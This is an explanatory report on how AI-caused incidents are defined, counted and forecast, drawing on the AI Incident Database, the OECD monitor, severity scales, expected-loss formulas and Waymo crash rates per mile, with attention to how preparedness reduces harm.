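# How often AI will cause harmful incidents, how severe they will be, and what preparedness changes

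## What counts as an AI-caused incident, and how frequency, severity and preparedness are measured

An AI-caused incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system is a material cause of real harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a thief cloning an executive's voice to empty a company account, and police arresting the wrong person after a faulty face match. Researchers, insurers and governments try to estimate how often such incidents will happen, how much harm each will do, and what difference planning makes. Planning can matter because a fraud that a bank reverses within an hour costs far less than the same fraud discovered a month later.

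Organised record-keeping of AI incidents is recent. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive run by a nonprofit, opened in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine already had similar reporting systems. The people who keep AI incident records still disagree about which events to count, and most of the events they record are not the kind that could do the most damage.

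### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's definitions separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health
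- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property. The definition includes harm caused before anyone uses the system, so a company that infringes copyright while training a model may already have caused an incident. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Near misses count as hazards.

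*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. A near miss can therefore count as an incident in the AIID. For example, if a bank employee stops a victim who is about to wire money to a scammer with a cloned voice, AIID editors would log an incident, while the OECD would class the event as a hazard if the call did no other harm. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether it is true.

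AIID editors also consider who or what prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the editors log a near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule keeps trivial faults out of the archive, but it also means that safety researchers will find few records there of built-in safeguards that succeeded.

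Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They arrange the possibilities as stages, starting with a hazard, which is a condition of the system such as a software flaw. When the system meets an outside environment, the hazard becomes a situation, which may end in a near miss or a harm event. Like the AIID, they call both outcomes incidents. It is cleaner for arithmetic to count only harm events as incidents, because a near miss has a severity of zero and would lower the average severity.

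Even with a settled definition, editors have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. AIID editors may record a coordinated disinformation campaign as one incident and may also give a single episode within it a separate record. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that some AIID records describe one documented harm, while others combine many related harms. The number of records is therefore lower than the number of harms, by an unknown amount.

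### When a person, a system and an institution all contributed

One of Hoffmann's cases shows how hard it is to establish what caused a harm. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass an English test, and the testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS required two employees to agree before invalidating a result, and its reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. ETS passed the list to the British government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

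AIID editors use a but-for test. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system's output or action. In the ETS case the answer is no, so the software was a cause. By the same test, the reviewers were also a cause, since ETS could not have invalidated a result without their agreement. So was the government, which could have asked why nearly every candidate appeared to have cheated. The test identifies contributors but does not measure how much each contributed. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that an implicated system need not be the sole or even the main cause, and that developers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility.

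The OECD's reporting form handles the problem by letting people select more than one link between a system and an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists six: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. The visa case plausibly fits at least three of them. Allowing several answers reflects how such events unfold, but a tally by cause will add up to more than the number of incidents, and a claim like "AI caused 40% of these losses" has no clear meaning without a rule for dividing the blame.

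Harm that might have happened without AI is also hard to classify. A swindler who used a cloned voice might have cheated the same victim with an ordinary phone call. Whether that counts as "substantially the same way" is a matter of judgement, and the judgement affects the totals. If swindlers using AI take $100 million in a year and would have taken $60 million without it, the gross loss is $100 million, but AI added only $40 million. Published figures for AI-related losses are often gross, because calculating the added loss requires knowing how much would have been lost without AI.

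Direct evidence of what would have happened without the AI is rare. Hoffmann reports one instance from the American courts. After an appeal reduced a defendant's sentence, the judge admitted that a risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had pushed towards a harsher one. Usually no one makes such an admission. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) judge that the causal roles of AI are far more indirect and diffuse than those behind smoking or climate change. If they are right, counts of AI-caused incidents will remain somewhat uncertain however good the reporting becomes.

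### Frequency, exposure and rate

Frequency is the number of incidents in a given period. Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced them, such as miles driven or tasks run. The rate is frequency divided by exposure.

An AI system that causes fewer incidents than another can still have a higher incident rate. Suppose one coding agent, an AI program that carries out multi-step software work on its own, destroys customers' files 60 times in a year, and another does so 12 times. If the first ran 30 million tasks and the second ran 1 million, their rates are 2 and 12 incidents per million tasks, so the second destroys files six times as often per task.

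The number of incidents can rise even as the rate per use falls. If use of a system grows fivefold while its incident rate halves, there will be two and a half times as many incidents. The growing counts in incident databases could come from more use, worse systems, more press attention or some mixture of these. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure. For most AI systems, no such figure is public. For example, no one outside a company knows how many times its chatbot gave medical advice last year.

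### Severity on a five-level scale

Severity is the harm done by one incident. Deaths and dollars are the easiest units, but much AI harm fits neither, so researchers often use graded scales. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave such a scale to a panel of 272 experts, and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published it in full. It covers ten kinds of harm, among them damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. The anchors for physical harm and financial loss are these:

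| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

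In the financial column, "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $40 billion belongs to no level. Saeri and colleagues give the same two figures in their paper. A rater considering such a loss must choose one of the two levels, and so decide whether the event counts as a catastrophe.

The columns do not match each other well either. If casualties mean deaths, the scale equates one death with $1 million at the bottom of level 3 (one death or $1 million) and level 4 (100 deaths or $100 million), but with only $100,000 at the bottom of level 5. Raters were told to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm, so a purely financial loss of $120 billion gets the same rating as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent. For example, authoritarian lock-in, a permanent loss of political freedom, might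 be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The panel may also have been rating cumulative harm rather than harm from single incidents. Panellists rated the level of harm from each type of risk over five years, and the question did not limit them to one event. One panellist wrote that AI-enhanced drones had already caused "severe" harm, citing between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is a total over many attacks. On this reading, enough small frauds could add up to a catastrophe, so the panel's probabilities of catastrophe are not quite probabilities of a single catastrophic incident.

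An average of severity levels is useful for ranking risks by how worried experts are, but it doesn't measure how much money or how many lives are at stake. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* page defines "expected severity" as the average level weighted by probability. In its worked example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, which gives a score of 2.55. The catastrophic outcome contributes 0.25 of that score, about a tenth, but more than three quarters of the expected financial loss. A 5% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $5 billion, while the other four outcomes, each at the top of its financial band, together add about $1.5 billion.

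### Expected loss and the chance of at least one event

The first of two basic formulas combines frequency and severity. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by average severity:

L = N × S

Here N is the expected number of incidents in a year, S is the average harm per incident, and L is the long-run average loss per year.

The second formula gives the chance that at least one event of some kind happens within T years:

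P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Here λ is the rate in events per year, with time as the exposure, and exp is the exponential function. The formula comes from dividing the T years into n short slices. The chance of an event in each slice is about λT/n, so the chance of no event in any slice is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event.

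If λ is 0.01, or one event per century on average, the chance of at least one event is 9.5% over ten years and 39% over fifty. The formula can also convert a probability back to an annual rate, which helps compare forecasts with different horizons. For example, a 10% chance over five years corresponds to about 2.1% a year.

The derivation assumes a constant rate and independent events. AI puts both assumptions in doubt. Many businesses may rely on one model, so a single flaw could cause incidents at all of them in the same week. AI use is also growing fast, which can raise the rate. A changing rate is easy to handle by replacing λT with the sum of the yearly rates. If the rate starts at 1% and doubles every year, the sum over five years is 0.31 and the chance of at least one event is 27%. With a constant 1% rate, the chance would be 5%, so a forecaster who assumes last year's rate will continue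 can underestimate the five-year chance by a factor of about five.

Suppose a country has 300 small AI-caused incidents a year, each costing $100,000, and a 1% yearly chance of one event costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $30 million a year from the small incidents and $1 billion a year from the large event. The large event therefore accounts for more than thirty times as much expected loss, although in most decades it would add nothing to the incident count.

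Incident counts and expected loss can then move in opposite directions. Suppose a new policy prevents 60 of the small incidents but raises the yearly chance of the large event from 1% to 1.1%. The count falls by a fifth, but expected loss rises by $94 million a year, because the policy saves $6 million on small incidents and adds $100 million in expected loss from the large event.

The 1% figure is the weak point of this reasoning. In the example, the large event dominates as long as its yearly chance exceeds 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. No incident record can confirm or exclude a chance that small. Even if the true yearly chance were 1%, ten years would pass without such an event about 90% of the time. Estimates of the large event's contribution to the total have to come from other sources, such as expert judgement or heavy-tailed loss models, in which a few extreme events make up much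 of the total.

An average also doesn't show when losses occur. A country whose losses from the large event average $1 billion a year may pay nothing for a long time and then $100 billion at once, which may ruin firms and insurers that could have managed the same sum in instalments. This justifies spending somewhat more on avoiding or softening the large event than its expected loss alone would.

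### Where preparedness acts

Expected loss is the product of exposure, rate and severity, since frequency is exposure multiplied by rate. Prevention makes an incident less likely, usually by lowering the rate (for instance, through better testing) and sometimes by lowering exposure (as when a regulator bars a system from a risky use). Preparedness covers the plans, training, supplies and agreements that people put in place beforehand so that an incident does less damage. Response means detecting, containing and repairing an incident once it has begun, and recovery is the return to normal operation. Preparedness, response and recovery mainly reduce severity.

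An incident's severity depends largely on how long the disruption lasts, so preparedness can reduce severity without changing the number of incidents. Suppose two hospitals each suffer one AI-assisted attack that knocks out their computer systems, costing $3 million at once and $1 million for every day of disruption. The hospital without a plan takes twelve days to recover and loses $15 million, while the one with tested backups and rehearsed paper procedures takes four days and loses $7 million.

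Bernardi and colleagues offer a more detailed map. They describe a causal chain in which someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and wider impact follows from that. Developers and regulators can step in at the first two links, for example by withholding a dangerous model. The paper's argument is that this gets harder as training costs fall and more groups can build capable systems, so society also needs measures further down the chain. It sorts these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates them with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, meaning fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees:

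- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep its staff's contact details out of the criminal's reach.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed once it is under way. The company can train employees to recognise such emails.
- Remedy limits the damage after the criminal has got in. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are worth less.

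Punishment belongs under avoidance even though it comes after the act, because the threat of it deters.

An invented example shows how the three kinds of measure enter the formulas. In this example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so there are 50 incidents and an expected loss of $10 million. The loss falls to $8 million if avoidance cuts the attempts by a fifth, if defence cuts the success rate from 5% to 4%, or if remedy cuts the cost of each success to $160,000. Because the factors multiply, all three together reduce the loss to about $5.1 million. Avoidance and defence each reduce the number of incidents from 50 to 40, but remedy leaves it at 50. Defence can also turn an incident into a near miss, which would be in a different category under the OECD's definitions but could still count as an incident in the AIID.

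Preparedness can change how likely a catastrophe is, as well as how much harm it does. Suppose a serious incident happens once in ten years on average, and one in ten of these grows into a catastrophe because nobody contains it. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 1%. Better containment that halves the share of escalating incidents lowers this to 0.5%, even if AI systems fail just as often. The OECD's category of "disaster" also depends on preparedness. Perset and Aranda reserve the word for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed its own capacity to cope, so the same failure could be a disaster in one city but not in another.

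Resilience usually means the ability to absorb an incident, keep working and recover. Bernardi and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing measures against them, putting those measures in place and checking whether they work. Their paper is a scheme for generating and sorting ideas, and they make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. How much anti-phishing training reduces losses, for example, is a separate empirical question.

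Measuring the effect of preparedness means comparing the loss that occurred with the loss that would have occurred without the preparation. This raises the same problem as deciding whether AI caused an incident, since both require estimating what would have happened otherwise. Written plans and completed drills are easy to count, but they measure effort. Days to recovery and the share of stolen money that banks recover come closer to measuring the reduction in loss, though they can overstate it if the better-prepared organisations also happened to face milder attacks.

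## What the rising counts in incident databases show

Most claims that AI incidents are rising rest on the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose entries begin as press reports. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about a harm involving AI. A human editor then decides whether the event fits the definition and whether the archive already covers it. A new event gets an incident ID, and later reports of it go under the same ID. The archive had 6,173 reports as of May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). At around the same time it had 1,460 incidents, or about four reports for each.

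Most submissions come from a small group of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in incidents they happen to read about, though some run keyword searches.

An incident reaches the archive only if it passes six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. A contributor then has to find the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining incidents passed each stage, fewer than 2% would enter the archive. Mengesha and colleagues expect a viral story about an American chatbot to get through easily, but not a case of a credit-scoring model penalising certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, because no journalist may ever report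 it.

Companies know of many failures that the press never hears about. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that they rarely share these failures because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain a candid written account of a harm and use it as evidence. McGregor founded the AIID expecting companies and governments to contribute their own data, but writes that this has not happened as hoped.

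### Yearly totals and quarterly batches

The most quoted yearly incident counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the AI field. It reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022.

Other sources give different totals for the same years, mainly because AIID editors keep adding old events. A forecasting team using the database in 2025 had 215 incidents for 2024, 18 fewer than Stanford. Stanford HAI warns that its totals may not match the live database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart that uses the Index's figures, carries the same warning.

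The Index gave the same figure for 2024, 233, in its 2025 edition. Editors have since added more events from that year to the database, including seven between November 2025 and January 2026, so Stanford HAI seems to have kept the older total. This may make the comparison with 2025 fairer, because if each figure dates from a few months after the end of its year, both leave out late entries. A recount of both years from the live database would include an extra year of late entries for 2024.

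Incidents can also be counted by the date they entered the database. Atherton (2025) logged 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The next two quarters added 108 and 109, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 for May to July 2026. The total for the year was 466, and most of the increase came in the last quarter.

Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading the jump as a surge in harm. Incidents are added after they happen, sometimes years later. Of the first 122 incidents in the May to July batch, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and 10 earlier, while three have no date. Only 41 of the 122, about a third, happened during those three months.

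The batch also reflects what the editor chose to look for. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those are among the 25 that Atherton groups under political influence operations. The equivalent group had 16 incidents in the previous quarter's batch. Without the Kosovo cases, the count would have fallen to 11 instead of rising by more than half. The earlier batch was also biased, because Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for missed cases, some from 2023 and 2024.

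These warnings do not always reach readers. In February 2026, Atherton wrote an informal blog post about a batch of database entries, with a heading that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described the post as a "study" that found such fraud happening on an industrial scale, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

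### The OECD's automated count

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates the work that AIID editors do by hand. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news-tracking service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events and writes a reason for each label. In one example the OECD published, the model classed a story about possible AI-assisted espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard because the article reported no actual harm.

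The OECD monitor's software produces much larger totals than the AIID. When the AIID had 1,460 incidents, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Stanford HAI puts the monitor's six-month average at 326 incidents a month in early 2026, with a peak of 435 in January. That average is nearly as many incidents as AIID editors recorded in all of 2025.

Some of the difference comes from wider coverage, since the software covers news in many languages. Some comes from duplication, because the software processes articles in a rolling four-day window and may count an article that appears a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also includes general stories about a type of harm that don't describe a single event.

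Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish a trend.

Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent counts would give, because both rely on press reports and probably draw on many of the same articles. If journalists became more interested in AI failures, both counts would rise.

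### More harm, more use, more reporting or a wider definition

A database's incident count rises when people use AI more, when that use causes harm more often, when a larger share of the harms reaches the editors, or when the editors define an incident more broadly.

Increased media coverage has almost certainly contributed to the rising counts. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article by Booth (2026), Atherton says the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD (2025) observes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is consistent with the press writing more about AI in general. Harm could still be growing, because stories about products and investment may have increased faster than stories about incidents.

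The effect of a wider definition is harder to judge. McGregor writes that after eight years the database "still constantly refines" its criteria for accepting incidents, so editors might accept an event today that they rejected in 2021. To measure the effect, someone would have to apply the current criteria to old rejected submissions.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm for one problem, conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers scaled this figure up to all major chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate how many of these conversations involved a harmful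 or inadequate response, arriving at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The absolute numbers are uncertain because OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, on which models probably do worse than usual, and because the calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave 59% weight to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling, 10% to both rising, and the rest to no clear classification.

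The falling rate would matter to engineers because it suggests that safer models helped. But a crisis line has to plan for the number of people in danger, which may have grown.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies about AI incidents, which provides a check that does not depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This suggests that the affected companies had more incidents, though their staff may also have become better at noticing them. The survey left out China and did not adjust for how much each company used AI.

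The actual number of harmful events has probably risen, because AI use has grown so quickly. The evidence doesn't show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous per use, and the chatbot estimates suggest they are becoming less dangerous.

### Which kinds of harm grew, and how severe they were

AIID totals count a wrong name at a graduation ceremony the same as a fatal crash. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity grades and consistent categories. A language model reads the reports attached to each AIID incident, classifies the event by cause, type of risk and risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and grades the harm in 13 categories. Users can then filter the incidents, for example to see only those with severe or catastrophic harm.

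In the tracker's classifications, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that the model classified as due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Booth, using the same tool, reports that malicious use has risen eightfold since 2022 and that reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

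More of the recorded harm therefore comes from people who deliberately misuse working systems, and making AI more reliable would not stop them. But part of the change may be due to which incidents journalists notice. A scam that uses a fake video of a prime minister is easy to recognise as an AI story, whereas a rejected loan applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is a reasonable standard, but a low one if experts often disagree about severity. MIT's tracker page gives no figure for the agreement and describes the supporting article as forthcoming. In January 2026, Booth described the approach as not yet fully validated. The researchers themselves call the patterns indicative. Even a model that grades well would reproduce any errors in the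 press reports.

Grading individual records is difficult partly because some cover many more harms than others. Mengesha and colleagues built a separate language-model tool to estimate how many harmful chatbot conversations each AIID record covered. For 2024 it found two matching records, with one harm each. For 2025 it found 12, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two broad records, one about a statement by OpenAI and one about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a good measure of what happened to users.

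### Borrowing methods from disease surveillance

Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. During an epidemic they rarely know the true number of infections, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is growing, has peaked or has settled at a steady level. They then choose measures to match. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for AI incidents.

Their method makes three corrections to the raw counts. It first estimates how many recent incidents have yet to enter the database, a technique called nowcasting. It then divides by exposure, and finally uses Google search interest to adjust for media attention where that seems to distort reporting. Statistical models look for changes in the corrected series, and experts assign each type of incident to one of six phases:

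1. No evidence that it has occurred
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
4. Persistently common, with no effective controls
5. Persistently common, but with controls that limit the harm
6. Rare because controls work

The phases are meant to guide preparation. A rare new type of incident might need only monitoring, while one that is increasing rapidly might justify audits or mandatory reporting.

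Abraham and colleagues tested the method on driverless cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. The AIID series barely tracked the official one. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant match. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

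κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and by this measure the AIID counts were almost no help in identifying the phase in the official record. This is the most direct test of whether press-based counts follow real events, and here they did not. The test covers only one technology, with at most four AIID incidents a month, and press-based counts might track other kinds of harm better.

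The paper proposes that experts interpret the counts. It demonstrates this with the AIID reports on driverless cars, using them to identify when companies had started or stopped operating in California. The demonstration is useful, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. A stronger test would ask experts to classify a series before seeing the official data.

No official record exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for exposure. The corrected series rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. A signal that early would give banks and schools more time to prepare, but the researchers found the shift by looking back over the whole series, and it is unclear whether they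 could have spotted it in 2022.

The choice of phase also involved judgement. The numerical rules put deepfakes in phase 5, where controls limit the harm, but Abraham and colleagues chose phase 4 because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at a structural level. They found that risk fell after TikTok adopted a deepfake policy in August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. They conclude that measures work when they reach a platform that can block the content. The TikTok result only weakly supports this, because the database had almost no deepfake incidents in 2020, so a few records could have produced the drop.

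Reporting delays also vary by type of incident. The average delay was 170 days for driverless-car incidents, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Deepfakes may therefore make up a larger share of recent incidents now than they will once slower reports arrive. McGregor, a co-author of the proposal, told a workshop in May 2026 that nowcasting AI incidents was possible but "super hard".

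### A forecast of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents in 2030

A team that formed at a forecasting hackathon used the AIID to project incident counts to 2030. It took annual totals up to 2025, with MIT's risk categories attached, and fitted a Poisson regression. This is a standard method for counts of events. It assumes that the number of incidents in a year varies randomly around an expected value μ, and it models how μ changes over time. Leaving out some smoothing terms, the team's equation has this form:

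ln μ(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021)

Here t is the year, and a, b and c are numbers the regression estimates from the data. The last term is zero until 2021, so the slope is b before that year and b + c afterwards. Because the equation gives the logarithm of μ, a constant slope means constant percentage growth. If b + c is 0.37, for example, the expected count grows by about 45% a year.

The team gave recent years more weight and scaled up the incomplete 2025 total using the share of incidents that had usually arrived by the same month. A basic Poisson model assumes independent events and fairly small random variation. With 400 expected incidents, about 95% of years would fall between 360 and 440. Batches like the one from Kosovo break these assumptions, so the team ran simulations with a wider distribution to get its range.

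The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030. The forecast gives a 90% chance that the 2030 figure will fall between about 1,250 and 2,500. The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase.

That multiple depends on a doubtful baseline. The team divides by 215, which it calls the 2025 figure, but its table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. Dividing the same interval by the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI later reported for 2025 gives a multiple of about 3.5 to 7.

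For 2022 to 2024, the team tested the model by training it only on earlier years. Stanford's total adds a fourth comparison, although the 2025 forecast had the benefit of data from part of that year:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 |

The model's forecasts were too low in all three test years, by 5% to 19%. Their average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple projection of recent growth. The model had the lower average error only because of 2024, since the simple projection was closer in both earlier years.

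The interval has had less testing than its 90% label suggests. The team adjusted its width until it contained the totals for all three test years. An interval that contained the true total only 80% of the time would still pass this test about half the time. The tests also used forecasts made one year ahead, while the 2030 forecast is for five years ahead, and small differences in growth compound. Starting from 362, the 2030 total will land inside the interval only if annual growth, which was 55% in the latest year, averages between 28% and 47%.

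The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents, counted by the year they happened. Editors added 257 incidents between February and July, a pace of 514 a year, but some of those happened before 2026. If about three fifths were 2026 events, as in the latest batch, then roughly 165 incidents from 2026 were on record by the end of July, including 13 from January that editors had already entered. At an even pace, the forecast implies 256 by then. Late entries could close that gap, so the forecast will be hard to judge until well into 2027.

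The model's projections by incident type have already been less accurate. For 2025, it projected more incidents of misinformation and discrimination and slightly fewer of malicious use, but Booth reports that the first two fell and malicious use grew the most.

The model is a reasonable rough guide to how many records the AIID will contain a year or so ahead. Beyond that, the count depends heavily on the people who run the database. The team notes that one person compiled about half of the reports. The latest batch came to about 11 incidents a week, and reaching 1,902 in a year would take 37 a week. Editors could fall short of that pace even as harm grew, or easily exceed it by automating the work. The OECD's software already finds incidents at a pace of about 3,900 a year, well above the forecast's upper bound for 2030.

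The team recommends that policymakers prioritize the types of incidents with the largest projected counts. That would make sense if incidents were about equally harmful, but the model doesn't measure severity. It also extrapolates from past growth, so it can't predict kinds of events that aren't yet in the archive.

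## Robotaxi crashes as a rate measured per mile

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are one of the few uses of AI with public records of incidents, amount of use, and how well humans do the same task. American companies must report crashes to the federal government, the operator Waymo publishes its mileage, and police records show how often people crash in the same cities. These records make it possible to calculate a crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers. The incident databases cannot provide such a rate.

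Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, requires the crash reports under a standing order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which requires a person to stay attentive. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

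NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or no other vehicle was involved.

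The earlier version required companies to report every automated-vehicle crash, and to report the worst ones within one day. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports criticised this second change for reducing the data available to regulators. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules.

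NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects and expects to receive about 5,425 reports a year on automated vehicles. Many of the reported crashes involve very light contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### Waymo's rates and the human benchmark

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built the human benchmark from police records and state estimates of miles driven. They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own researchers led this work, and the company applies the same methods to newer data on its website:

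| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The rates imply about 3, 183 and 80 Waymo crashes respectively. The intervals in the last column come from applying the Poisson distribution to those counts and treating the human benchmark as exact. This is reasonable because the benchmark is based on billions of miles, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

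Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles. A typical crash involves almost two vehicles, so in 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human figure for crashes would make Waymo's crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, look nearly twice as high as it is.

Waymo's airbag crashes also show how a total can rise while the rate falls. An earlier Waymo analysis had 34 of them in 71.1 million miles:

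34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.48 per million miles

80 ÷ 271.3 = 0.29 per million miles

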